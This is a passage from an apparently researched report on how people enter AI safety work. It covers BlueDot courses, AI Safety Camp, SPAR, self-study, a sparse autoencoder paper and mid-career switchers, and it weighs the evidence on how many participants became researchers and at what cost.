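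Jones suggests that they may have had a better education, more free time or a better internet connection. Language could be another reason, since the judges marked projects partly on how well participants explained them, and that is harder in a second language. BlueDot decided not to use country to choose applicants, because it was unsure of the cause and thought doing so would be unfair.

Its data on jobs are similarly patchy. PhD students were the most likely to do a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). People with ordinary jobs attended the most sessions. Jones therefore planned to prioritise PhD students and to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates. He does not report how many people were in each group.

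BlueDot doesn't say which universities its alumni attended, though it names employers that have hired them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its description of the early-career people its technical course is for begins "You're at a top university or recently graduated". BlueDot invites people who don't fit the description to apply anyway, but a recent graduate of an unranked university could reasonably conclude that the course isn't meant for them.

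Another online course has published such data. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* lists participants' countries and universities, which include Oxford, Rochester and Zagreb. Of the 62 people in the country list, 32 were in the United States and ten were in non-Anglophone countries. According to the retrospective, 29% of participants had already completed BlueDot's alignment course or something similar. If one of them later got a safety job, both courses could claim the success, so adding up totals from different programmes would count some researchers twice.

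Without figures on universities, nobody outside BlueDot can say how many of the 123 people in its 2022 study graduated from non-elite universities, or whether such graduates entered the field at a lower rate than the others. BlueDot probably could, because it asked everyone who applied in 2022 for a CV or LinkedIn profile and has already worked out which of them went into AI safety. Sorting 342 people by where they took their first degree would take one person a day or two.

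## Remote research camps and part-time mentored projects

Someone who has finished an introductory course still has little to show an employer. A research camp can give them a real project, led by someone more experienced. Participants work online, so they don't have to move or give up a job or degree.

### How projects find their teams

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Its organisers invite outsiders to propose projects, help them improve their plans and let them recruit their own teams. For the 2026 camp, leads of research projects needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation or an earlier camp. The idea could be someone else's, as long as the lead understood it and gave credit. Leads sent in a draft by late September, discussed it with an organiser and had three more weeks to revise it. The organisers judged only the revised version.

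AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the web page for the 2026 camp, lists 27 public projects. Applications for team places opened in November, and people could apply for particular projects or for all of them at once. The project leads chose their own teams. From mid-January to 19 April, everyone worked ten hours a week and joined a weekly meeting, for a total of about 140 hours each.

Project leads look for very different backgrounds. One project, on drawing out rare and dangerous behaviour from AI agents, needed people who knew Python, statistics and something about AI safety. Another, which planned a YouTube channel on the risk of losing control of AI, preferred people who had taken a BlueDot course or read a little on LessWrong, but welcomed complete newcomers.

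The results vary just as much. AI Safety Camp's (2025) list of what that year's teams produced includes a paper by four people who found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation when it processes text, while Google's Gemma does not. They submitted it to AAAI, a large AI conference. A team of 23 studied how models work out the equation behind a series of numbers, and had preliminary results by the end. Another group campaigned rather than doing research, making short videos and handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. Fewer people have therefore done research at the camp than have attended it.

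AI Safety Camp's organisers don't expect much from the projects themselves. In January 2025 they argued that three months of part-time work is short, especially for people who must first get to know each other, and that what participants learn and whom they meet matter more.

In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, more experienced researchers propose and mentor the projects. SPAR asks mentors to have about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and to commit two to ten hours a week, according to its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised SPAR in its early days to match students around the world with advisers, according to its *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people start careers in AI safety, later took it over.

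SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and present their results at an online event that safety organisations attend. According to SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*, applicants range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and many of those accepted have never done research before. SPAR is a research camp, though it calls itself a fellowship. It is part-time and remote, and Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, described stipends only as an idea under consideration.

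AI Safety Camp can grow without finding many established researchers, because someone one year into a PhD can lead a project. But a reference from that person probably carries less weight than one from a SPAR mentor at Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute. For a participant from outside an elite university, that difference could matter more than the quality of the project.

Apart Research's sprints take much less time. They are weekend hackathons that people join online or at a local site. Participants form small teams around a theme and submit a short report to judges by the end of the weekend. Apart invites some of the promising teams to take their projects further. A weekend is long enough for people to find out whether they like research, but too short to give anyone much basis for writing them a reference.

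### Counting the researchers

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to estimate how many new researchers the camp had produced. Arb's Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They chose these camps because all three were online and enough time had passed for attendees to publish.

Holton and Yagudin looked for each person's publications on AI or AI safety from before and after the camp. They found 21 people who had published nothing before and at least one thing since, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. They call this the optimistic figure, since it counts all 21 as results of the camp. Many people attend a camp around the time they would have published their first paper anyway. The count also includes AI papers unrelated to safety.

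They then excluded anyone among the 21 who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course towards AI safety after attending.

| | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Of these, plausibly changed course | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey: called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
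| The same four as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Removing people with research experience makes the figure more cautious, but it also excludes some outcomes the organisers hoped for, such as a machine-learning researcher dropping other work for AI safety because of the camp. The publication test also misses anyone who took a safety job and never published. However, all 101 had applied to a programme about AI safety, so they were already interested in it, and some of the eight would surely have entered the field without the camp.

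The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only eight cases. If the 101 were a random sample of the people such camps attract, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 4% to 15%. That range accounts for chance, but not for mistakes about whose career the camp changed. Holton estimated, with 70% confidence, that the rate for future camps would be 5–10%.

Arb's survey of participants from every camp adds less. It got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although the number is five elsewhere in the assessment. Eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. Seventeen were working on AI safety or had a side project in it, which suggests that people who had stayed in the field were more likely to reply. The 1.6% in the table assumes that the camp was pivotal for none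 of the people who didn't reply, which is almost certainly too pessimistic.

### Who did the counting

Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of AI Safety Camp and have friends in its community. Arb disclosed this in a note added to the assessment. Holton investigated independently, according to the note, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the text before publication.

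Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and Arb presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produces. So at least one of the four or five people whose answers account for the survey's best result helped found the firm that ran the survey.

I would still take the 21 more or less at face value, because checking whether somebody has published leaves little room for favouritism. Cutting the 21 down to eight took judgement, and Arb names only two of the eight, so nobody else can check the other six. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear cases of people who changed course.

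### What a new researcher costs

Arb calculated the cost with a simple formula:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants and a conversion rate of 5–10%. Each new researcher would therefore cost between $6,000 (smallest budget, higher rate) and $60,000 (largest budget, lower rate). Using the full 4–15% range of conversion rates would widen this to between $4,000 and $75,000.

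The cost per new researcher varies mostly with the budget, and stipends account for most of the difference between a cheap camp and an expensive one. In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects with three organisers, or $300,000 to run 40 and pay stipends of $1,000 to $1,500. The cost of a new researcher therefore depends largely on whether stipends bring in people who couldn't otherwise take part. Stipends might make the difference for someone who would have to give up paid work, and the organisers say they offer them only to participants who indicate that the money would help.

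These estimates leave out the participants' own time. At 140 hours each, 100 people put in 14,000 hours, which is 1,400 to 2,800 hours for every new researcher. Most of that time isn't wasted, since people learn from it whether or not they stay in the field, but a funder's budget understates the resources the camp uses.

Arb compares its cost estimates for the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which average about $53,000 a year for people training themselves for AI safety work. Arb notes that the camp, though apparently cheaper, supports people at a different stage. A closer comparison is BlueDot's 2022 course, which cost roughly £7,500 to £15,000 for each additional person. Both estimates are too uncertain to show which program is more cost-effective.

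### Where the alumni came from

Arb gives four examples of researchers the camp has produced. From the survey, it picks Leech as typical and Lucius Bushnaq, then a research scientist at Apollo Research, as seeming to have had the most impact. From the eight who plausibly changed course, it picks Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical and Alex Mallen, then at the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, as having had the most impact.

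Knowing where these four people studied would help show whether the camp found people from outside elite universities or just gave elite graduates another route into AI safety. But Arb names a university only for Leech, who was doing a PhD at Bristol, which is not on Rose's list. It doesn't say where he took his first degree, and it gives only an employer for the other three. Even full records would be weak evidence, because Arb chose two of the four for being unusually successful.

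Another of Arb's examples, Rai (Michael) Pokorny, was an outsider to AI safety but was already a software engineer at Google before the camp. Pokorny afterwards joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Arb thinks the camp probably played a smaller part in this case. Google's hiring process is one of the most competitive in the industry, so an engineer there would probably have had other ways into the field, wherever they studied.

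Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports that SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees in 55 countries. The 15 universities on Rose's list are in a handful of countries, so at least 50 or so of the mentees must have been in countries without one. Some of those mentees may have studied abroad, and many of the others may have been at Oxford or Stanford. Still, a recruiter who visited only elite campuses could not have met all 309. The published evidence on AI Safety Camp is not enough to show the same about its participants.

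### What AI Safety Camp has reported since

By the time of Arb's assessment, projects that began at the camp had received roughly $600,000 in grants. AI Safety Camp now puts the total at $1.4 million. Nearly two thirds of this went to two projects, with $594,000 for one on policy for high-risk AI and $305,000 for one on whether advanced AI is inherently unsafe. The money is good evidence that the camp sometimes starts lasting projects, but we can't infer much from it about the typical participant.

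The organisers also keep a list of positions that alumni have taken. Excluding internships, scholarships and contract work, the list had 22 jobs when Arb quoted it and 29 in the later appeal, which also lists at least 16 founders. Arb put the total number of participants at 249, and the ninth camp alone had another 159, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Together, the jobs and founders make about 45 positions among some 400 people, or around 11%. However, one person can account for two positions, and the organisers list only the positions they know about.

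Other programmes also count some of these careers in their totals. The list includes two founders of Apollo Research, which MATS counts among its successes, and a founder of BlueDot. Both programmes may deserve credit, since a person may need a camp first and a fellowship later.

The organisers do not count every job on the list as a success. They think positions at OpenAI do more harm than good, and they have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build human-level AI. Many people in the field, however, would consider such a job one of the best outcomes a newcomer could hope for.

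The camp has little money. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, its coordinator, Remmelt Ellen, set a goal of $300,000 for the 2026 camp. Ellen raised $45,115, just over the $40,000 needed for a version with 25 projects. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for $90,000 for the next camp and promised to check each project's research assumptions more rigorously before accepting it. That might improve the projects, but it could also exclude some of the unusual ones that the camp exists to try.

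The camp's format has also changed since the last edition Arb tracked, which ended in 2022. Established researchers proposed many of that edition's projects, whereas leads now come through open applications and often have much less experience. Newcomers in 2022 also had fewer programmes to choose from. The 7.9% therefore reflects what the camp did then better than what it does now.

### SPAR's growth

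Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. It attributes the increase partly to recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which many applicants cited as the reason for their interest.

| Round | Projects | Applications | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | not published | 309 |
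| Spring 2026 | 130+ | 2,400 | 400+ |
| Autumn 2026 | not published | 6,000 | well over 500 (expected) |

Kairos has also begun to look at what participants do afterwards. It had an AI agent search for everyone who had taken part in its programmes, and staff then checked each person who seemed to have a full-time role in AI safety. They found about 80 at organisations they believe genuinely work on AI safety or policy.

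Kairos calls this count conservative. Its method is sensible because a search doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and the manual check should remove most of the agent's mistakes. A search is more likely to miss people with little online presence, so the real number may well be higher.

The 80 are not all SPAR alumni. Kairos also supports campus groups, runs workshops and has a residency for people who do operations and other non-research work. It doesn't say how many of the 80 came through each program or how many are researchers, so the figure doesn't show how many productive researchers SPAR has added to the field.

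Kairos said in 2026 that it had trained at least 1,000 people, so the 80 with full-time jobs are at most 8% of them. This is close to Arb's 7.9% for AI Safety Camp only by coincidence, because Arb counted people who had started publishing and seemed to have changed course, while Kairos counted people with full-time jobs, whether or not they would have found one anyway. Kairos's share should rise with time, since hundreds of its participants did not take part until 2026, and many were students who could not yet have taken a full-time job.

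Kairos believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of the 80, because many had been through no other AI safety programme and because it surveys people before and after they take part. It has not published the survey results. A testimonial on SPAR's site shows how hard it is to tell how much a programme helped. A participant was offered an AI safety role at Google during the programme and started as it ended. She thought the experience had helped her get the job, which is plausible, but she may already have been a strong candidate when she joined SPAR.

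Kairos now estimates that the most promising participants take five to nine months to start useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. In SPAR, this group is roughly the top tenth of participants, by Kairos's judgment. Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is that people feel more urgency, and it has seen some drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to move into the field. Not everybody can afford to do that, so a faster route may favour people with savings or family money.

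### One place for every twelve applicants

About one applicant in twelve gets into SPAR, which received 6,000 applications for somewhat more than 500 places. In the spring it was about one in six. The 6,000 are probably separate people, because Kairos's job advertisement gives "2,000+ applicants" for a typical earlier round, but some could be multiple applications from the same person, since people apply to individual projects.

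That makes SPAR more selective than BlueDot's alignment course, which was accepting 28% of applicants in March 2025, and nearly as selective as the fellowships, which accept 1–5%. Anyone can still apply, but that is little help to people who have no realistic chance of getting in.

The odds may not have worsened much for strong applicants. Kairos reports that many of the new applications are of lower quality, and that the number of good ones has grown more slowly than the total. Suppose 800 strong applicants competed for 400 places in the spring, and 1,000 for 500 places in the autumn. A strong applicant would have had a one-in-two chance both times, even though the overall acceptance rate had halved. If the number of strong applicants had instead doubled to 1,600 in the autumn, the chance would have fallen to less than a third. Kairos has not published the figures needed to tell which case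 is closer to the truth.

Mentors choose the participants, not SPAR's staff, so each mentor decides what counts as strong. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends that people interested in technical work complete ARENA, a free curriculum in machine learning for AI safety, and try to reproduce results from published papers. It tells people interested in policy to collect good samples of their writing. Anyone with a computer and enough spare time can do these things. But SPAR also says that earlier research experience always helps, and students at large research universities can get it in a professor's lab, while students at colleges where nobody does research have to find it elsewhere. So even a mentor who ignores university names may choose mostly people from well-known ones.

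Applicants who know how SPAR's selection process works can improve their chances. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. This may be partly because keener and better-prepared people apply to more projects. But SPAR considers each application separately, so applying to more projects should also help, at least for those who have time to answer each project's questions. A student whose friends have been through SPAR probably knows this already, and others can learn it from the advice page if they find it.

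Having 6,000 applications to read creates another risk for unusual candidates. Kairos says the surge has forced it to automate more of its screening. Automation could help outsiders if applicants are scored on their work and not on where they studied. But it could hurt them if a system trained on earlier decisions scores applicants higher for resembling the people mentors chose before.

AI Safety Camp is much easier to get into than SPAR. About 220 people applied to join teams for the 2024 camp, and roughly 130 took part as team members. Its leads are less experienced than SPAR's and it has far fewer places, but it is probably the better choice for someone with an unusual background and no research to show. It also has less money to expand. It raised about $45,000 from donors for its 2026 edition, while Kairos has secured $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years on SPAR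 and its other programmes.

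## Self-study and mid-career switches

People turned down by a research camp can still do a safety project alone. Others enter the field after years in a different job, often by studying in the evenings. These routes are harder to measure than courses and camps because nobody keeps a list of the people who try them, so most of the evidence comes from individual careers.

### Learning alone and proving it

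ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a common starting point for technical work. It teaches a programme in person and publishes its exercises for free, so anyone can work through them at home. Learners build and train small versions of the networks behind language models, then examine what happens inside them. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $1 million to ARENA in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

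The material is hard even for people who already program. Deco, who came from app development, spent two months of a summer on ARENA and a bootcamp called ARBOx, and writes in *Deco's quick takes* that the linear algebra and the workings of language models seemed completely foreign at first.

Finished exercises show an employer that an applicant has covered the basics, as a university transcript does, but they are weaker evidence because nobody marks them.

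The next step is usually to replicate a published experiment. Learners already know what the result should be, so they can tell when their code is wrong without asking a supervisor. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2024) is one person's code companion to an Anthropic paper of the same name. Its author found the paper in autumn 2023, began redrawing a few of the graphs out of interest, and by the following spring had decided to reproduce all of them. Participants in BlueDot Impact's courses do similar work, and posts on the organization's blog (2026) include a reproduction of a study on whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things.

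A replication shows that someone can get an experiment to work and finish it, which an employer might otherwise learn from a master's dissertation. It gives little evidence of whether they can choose a good question. It also proves less than it did a few years ago, because AI models can now write much of the code, and BlueDot has a post encouraging participants to let them.

Posting the results publicly lets strangers look for mistakes, as an examiner would, and shows whether the person can explain the work. Useful tools or teaching materials can also attract attention. Adam Karvonen wrote an introduction to a popular interpretability method that ranked at or near the top of Google's results, and he helps maintain software that other researchers use to apply the method. Karvonen has also received a one-year grant for independent research, spent two periods at MATS, and published three conference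 papers as first author.

People who study alone most need someone who can vouch for them, as a supervisor would at a university. An open research group can fill this gap. The best known is EleutherAI, which organises much of its work on a public chat server where volunteers can join projects. It can also give them computing power. Because employers rely so heavily on references, joining such a group probably helps an outsider more than another month of exercises.

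Finally, a small grant pays for time to study and, like a scholarship, shows that someone has reviewed the plan and thought it worth funding. One student applied on Manifund, a website for funding small projects, for a grant to support six months of self-directed study alongside a degree. The student would recompute the headline results of published safety tests with proper statistics, check whether the tests catch deliberately planted problems, and use the finished work to support an application to a top fellowship. Gavin Leech, the Arb director who called AI Safety Camp pivotal, recommended the grant.

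Self-study more often supplements a degree than replaces one. An interviewer who spoke to eleven safety researchers some years ago found that all had studied a scientific or technical subject at university. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one.

### A paper from outside the universities

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), an interpretability paper, is the best-known result of this way of working. None of its five authors listed a university department. Hoagy Cunningham listed EleutherAI and MATS, Aidan Ewart listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Logan Riggs listed EleutherAI, Lee Sharkey listed Apollo Research, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation.

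The paper addresses a basic obstacle to understanding language models. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which the model has more ideas to represent than numbers, so it stores each idea as a pattern across many numbers, and these patterns overlap.

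A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the separate patterns. It takes the activations *x* and computes

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of the matrix *M* is one candidate pattern, or feature, and *c* records how strongly each feature is present. The offset *b* is learned along with *M*, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second line adds the features back together in those strengths to make *x̂*, a copy of the original activations. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make this quantity as small as possible:

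‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The first term is large when the copy is poor, and the second is large when many features are active at once. The number α sets the balance between them. The network therefore has to rebuild each list of activations from a few features in a big dictionary.

To test whether people could understand the features, the team had GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and describe it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the model's early layers, the features scored far higher than those from older statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it worsened the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction.

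Cunningham and colleagues openly reported how much the method missed. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about what comes next. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options.

The experiment did not require a university laboratory. It used small, public models, and a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, which anyone can rent for a few dollars.

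### How the five came to write it

The idea came from Sharkey, who in 2022 had shown with two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Their code was proprietary. On 2 June 2023 Cunningham and Riggs posted *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication with public code. They thanked Sharkey for answering questions and invited anyone interested in similar work to get in touch. Two weeks later, in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they reproduced the core results of a follow-up on very small language models.

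On the same day, Huben published an explanation of Sharkey's method on the personal blog *From AI to ZI* and thanked Riggs and Cunningham for their help. Huben and Sharkey both co-authored the paper, which came out in September, less than four months after the first replication. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, later accepted it.

A public replication led to a collaboration with the original researcher, which is roughly what people who recommend self-study hope will happen. But the four months understate how much experience the two already had. Cunningham had been posting about AI safety under the name Hoagy since 2019, and in 2022 had tried to rebuild another published system, EfficientZero. Ewart had been programming for more than eight years.

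The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs, and Open Philanthropy supported Huben. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI with computing. Cunningham credits MATS with a great deal of help, but the first replications came before that round of MATS began. MATS fairly lists the paper among its fellows' work, though self-study and EleutherAI also contributed to it.

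The authors' universities are only partly known. Ewart was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Bristol, which is not on Rose's list, when ICLR accepted the paper. Ewart (2024) describes doing safety research in free time. Ewart later had a fellowship at Anthropic and in January 2026 joined the technical AI safety team at the funder Coefficient Giving.

Sharkey, the famous paper's senior author, did go to an elite university but switched to AI from public health. According to Sharkey's CV (2021), Sharkey took a first degree at Cambridge, then spent a year in clinical medicine in London and several years at the World Health Organization, mostly as a consultant. Sharkey began moving into AI in mid-2017, took one master's degree at Glasgow, started another run jointly by the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, and received $44,668 from the Long-Term Future Fund for independent research.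 The paper came six years after the decision to switch.

The paper gives no university for Cunningham, Riggs or Huben, three of its five authors, so it can't show that the group came mainly from outside elite universities. But it is good evidence that people can do influential safety research without a university post, and that a Bristol undergraduate can be a lead author.

### How the method has fared

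MATS counts 1,062 citations of the paper. If its total for all fellows includes these, the paper accounts for about a twelfth of that total.

The large AI companies quickly adopted the method. Anthropic published its own version in October 2023 and applied it in May 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed variants. But Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had already replicated Sharkey's first experiment by June 2023, so the field would probably have had the method within weeks even without Cunningham and Riggs's work. The group contributed an early demonstration with public code that people outside the companies could build on.

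Since then, researchers have found problems with the method. In March 2024 Huben looked for 180 features of the board in a model trained on the game Othello and found only nine. Other researchers showed that an apparently clear feature can fail to respond to some obvious examples because a more specific feature has absorbed them. Researchers also disagree about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning features up or down. AxBench found that simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoders, and another paper responded that the autoencoders can do better. Stanford University's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions this exchange.

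Two of the original authors now work on other methods. Sharkey leads a team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and says the earlier approach "has various issues", citing a long review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The team's newer method breaks down a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than its activations. Riggs, also known as Riggs Smith, is working on a different kind of network that should be easier to interpret from the start.

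Others are still trying to repair or explain the method, for example in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). The method may prove less useful for safety than people hoped in 2023. That would not make the work poor evidence of its authors' ability, since several well-funded laboratories also pursued the method.

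### Who switches in mid-career

Career changers make up more of the field than the attention to campuses suggests. Around the end of 2024, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to a claim that university clubs had been the main source of people for alignment work. He said that only about 20% of the scholars in roughly the last four MATS programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of the people accepted tended to be working professionals. The remaining 30% or so must have been mostly graduate students.

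Kidd also ranked the main sources of applicants in the latest round. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, BlueDot's courses (then called AI Safety Fundamentals), LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups.

The ranking covers how people came to apply to MATS, which may be long after they first heard about AI safety. A software engineer who applied because a friend recommended it may have met that friend in a student group at Oxford. The ranking therefore doesn't conflict with Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which university groups were a common influence. Kidd gave no percentages for the sources and did not say where the professionals had studied. The figures show that most MATS scholars are not current undergraduates, but they don't show how many of those scholars graduated from elite universities.

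### What carries over

Software experience carries over most directly, since much safety research consists of running experiments on models. Lucy Farnik became a senior developer at a start-up at 18, worked there for four years while finishing school and a degree at Bristol, and began AI research in January 2023. Farnik soon had placements in interpretability and a co-authored conference submission. Leech and Ewart were also at Bristol, so people from outside the elite list may also come in clusters, with one person's success making others aware of the field.

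Physicists know statistics and have practice drawing conclusions from noisy data. Stefan Heimersheim did a PhD in astronomy at Cambridge on signals from the early universe, then worked on interpretability at the safety nonprofits Apollo Research and FAR.AI. He is now at Google DeepMind. Security specialists are used to asking how an attacker would get around a safeguard, which people who test and monitor models constantly have to do. People from policy know how governments write and enforce rules, which few machine-learning researchers have had to learn.

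How much mid-career switchers still have to learn depends on the job. A software engineer who wants to do research needs to learn machine learning and develop a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, which takes longer. Several people in one set of interviews thought that an experienced manager or communications specialist could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research jobs in weeks, whereas a newcomer would need years to develop the manager's judgement. If they are right, the field would often do better to teach experienced professionals about AI safety than to train people already interested in AI safety for those professions.

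### Three attempts

Milos Borenovic, one of the more successful career switchers, tells his story in *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, a 2026 podcast episode from BlueDot Impact. He studied electrical engineering in Belgrade, where he wrote two papers for extra points and got a state scholarship for his master's as the last person above the cutoff. He then did a PhD in Britain, led a team of 25 that built a long-range radar, and became chief executive of TradeCore, a financial software company.

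Borenovic left TradeCore in 2023, partly because ChatGPT had made him uneasy about where AI was heading and partly because the company had large debts and was a struggle to run. The next year he took two BlueDot courses. He then worked alone on a blog and a website about AI risks, but now thinks he should have got to know people in the field first. Someone he met with BlueDot's help introduced him to an investor in safety projects, who introduced him to Lucid Computing. He is now its chief product officer, a job in product management rather than research. Lucid works on ways to verify which AI models are running on which chips.

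In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes trying to move into AI safety. She became worried about AI in late 2025 and was soon volunteering for two AI safety organisations. She researched users' needs and led a page redesign for one, and rebuilt the other's whole site. She also took courses, attended a conference and sought careers advice, while treating her paid work "like a side project". Six months later she had promising leads but no contract yet.

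Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public. Ben West, who hires for such jobs, replied that candidates should instead "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for". This advice suits researchers, because their code and papers can be public, but it is harder to follow for someone who is good at running an office.

A third account comes from a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in American federal, state and local government. Several people in AI safety had said that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to be a good fit. The public health worker found this a strange view of a profession that constantly has to act on new problems with too little information. The remarks came up in general conversation and in discussions of particular projects, not as the stated reason for refusing a job, but they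 would still discourage most people from applying. Sharkey's years at the World Health Organization suggest that this prejudice can keep good researchers out of the field, although Sharkey was much earlier in a career and retrained at length before doing the work that established it.

### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle is money. A 40-year-old who spends six months on unpaid projects may give up a salary that supports a family, whereas a student gives up some free time. Karen Maria Alston, commenting on Marais's post, asked whether the field was choosing people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute the most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn.

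Money also affects whether self-study is possible. BlueDot's career grants and the Long-Term Future Fund can replace a salary for a while, but applying takes time and the outcome is uncertain. In one set of interviews with 18 experienced professionals, only three had won a career grant or a paid fellowship.

Mid-career switchers also face a drop in rank. A person with 15 years' experience often has to compete with students for the same fellowships, which may mean moving to another city for three months on a stipend. Jobs that require experience can be slow to fill. One of the 18 went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, more than they would have expected for a more senior job elsewhere. Because few people are available to supervise newcomers, employers want recruits who can, in the words of a post on BlueDot's blog, "hit the ground running". This should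 favour experienced people, but only if employers recognise their experience.

*AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the page for a 2026 event, says that the way into the field is largely informal and depends mostly on referrals and familiarity with the field. People from other fields can still get in. Joping Chai, one of the event's panellists, joined Apollo Research after working in consulting, online shopping and Singapore's civil service. Aleksei Khvostov says that outsiders can't tell which signals count, whether writing, volunteering or technical side projects, and so can't use their past work to prove themselves.

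An anonymous commenter on Marais's post who had struggled to find work blamed hiring practices that favour new graduates of elite universities and people moving between effective altruism organisations. If that is right, career changers and graduates of little-known universities face much the same problem, because employers have to judge unfamiliar evidence and find it easier to choose someone whose record resembles that of the last person hired. But the commenter is not impartial, and the claim would need hiring records to support it.

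### The people who leave no story

Success stories are easy to find. A school principal in Abu Dhabi who became an AI safety adviser wrote *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition*. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025) features a politics graduate who received 700 job rejections before becoming an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind, and two analysts who left a bank to start a company that helps insurers price AI risks.

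These success stories are subject to survivorship bias because they leave out the people who gave up. Someone who tried the same 15 things and failed would have had little reason to publish a list of them, and a podcast host is unlikely to invite a person who stopped after the 700th rejection. If 50 people have published success stories, the success rate is 50% if 100 people tried and 1% if 5,000 did, and the stories don't show how many tried.

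The sparse autoencoder paper has the same weakness, since it is included here because it became famous. Many other people who replicated a paper in 2023 and posted the code must have heard nothing back. The case is also old. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so a similar replication today has far more competition for attention.

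Accounts of failure can make the switch look harder than it is. Seven of the 18 professionals said they had reached a point where carrying on seemed unsustainable, but most of the 18 had come forward after reading an article about problems in AI safety hiring. People who had found a job easily were probably less likely to respond. The interviewers also did not separate those who had already made the switch from those still trying, so seven in 18 is not a failure rate.

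Calculating a true success rate requires a list of people made before their outcomes were known. BlueDot had such a list for its 2022 course. For self-study, the closest equivalent is the records of funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which include the name of everyone they have paid to study. Looking these people up, as Arb did with camp attendees, would show how many became researchers, but it would leave out everyone who studied without a grant, who may well be the majority.

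## Researchers from universities outside the English-speaking world

Open routes into the field should matter most to people who live far from its main employers, and many of these people studied in countries where English is not the main language. Nobody appears to have counted AI safety researchers by the country where they studied, but there are counts of papers by country. Non-English-speaking countries produce a large share of this research, though the exact share depends on what counts as safety.

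### Papers by country

The newest counts of safety articles by country are in *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly works. ETO counts an article once for each country where an author's institution is located, so a paper by researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua counts for both the United States and China. It also lists top-cited articles, meaning the most-cited tenth from each year.

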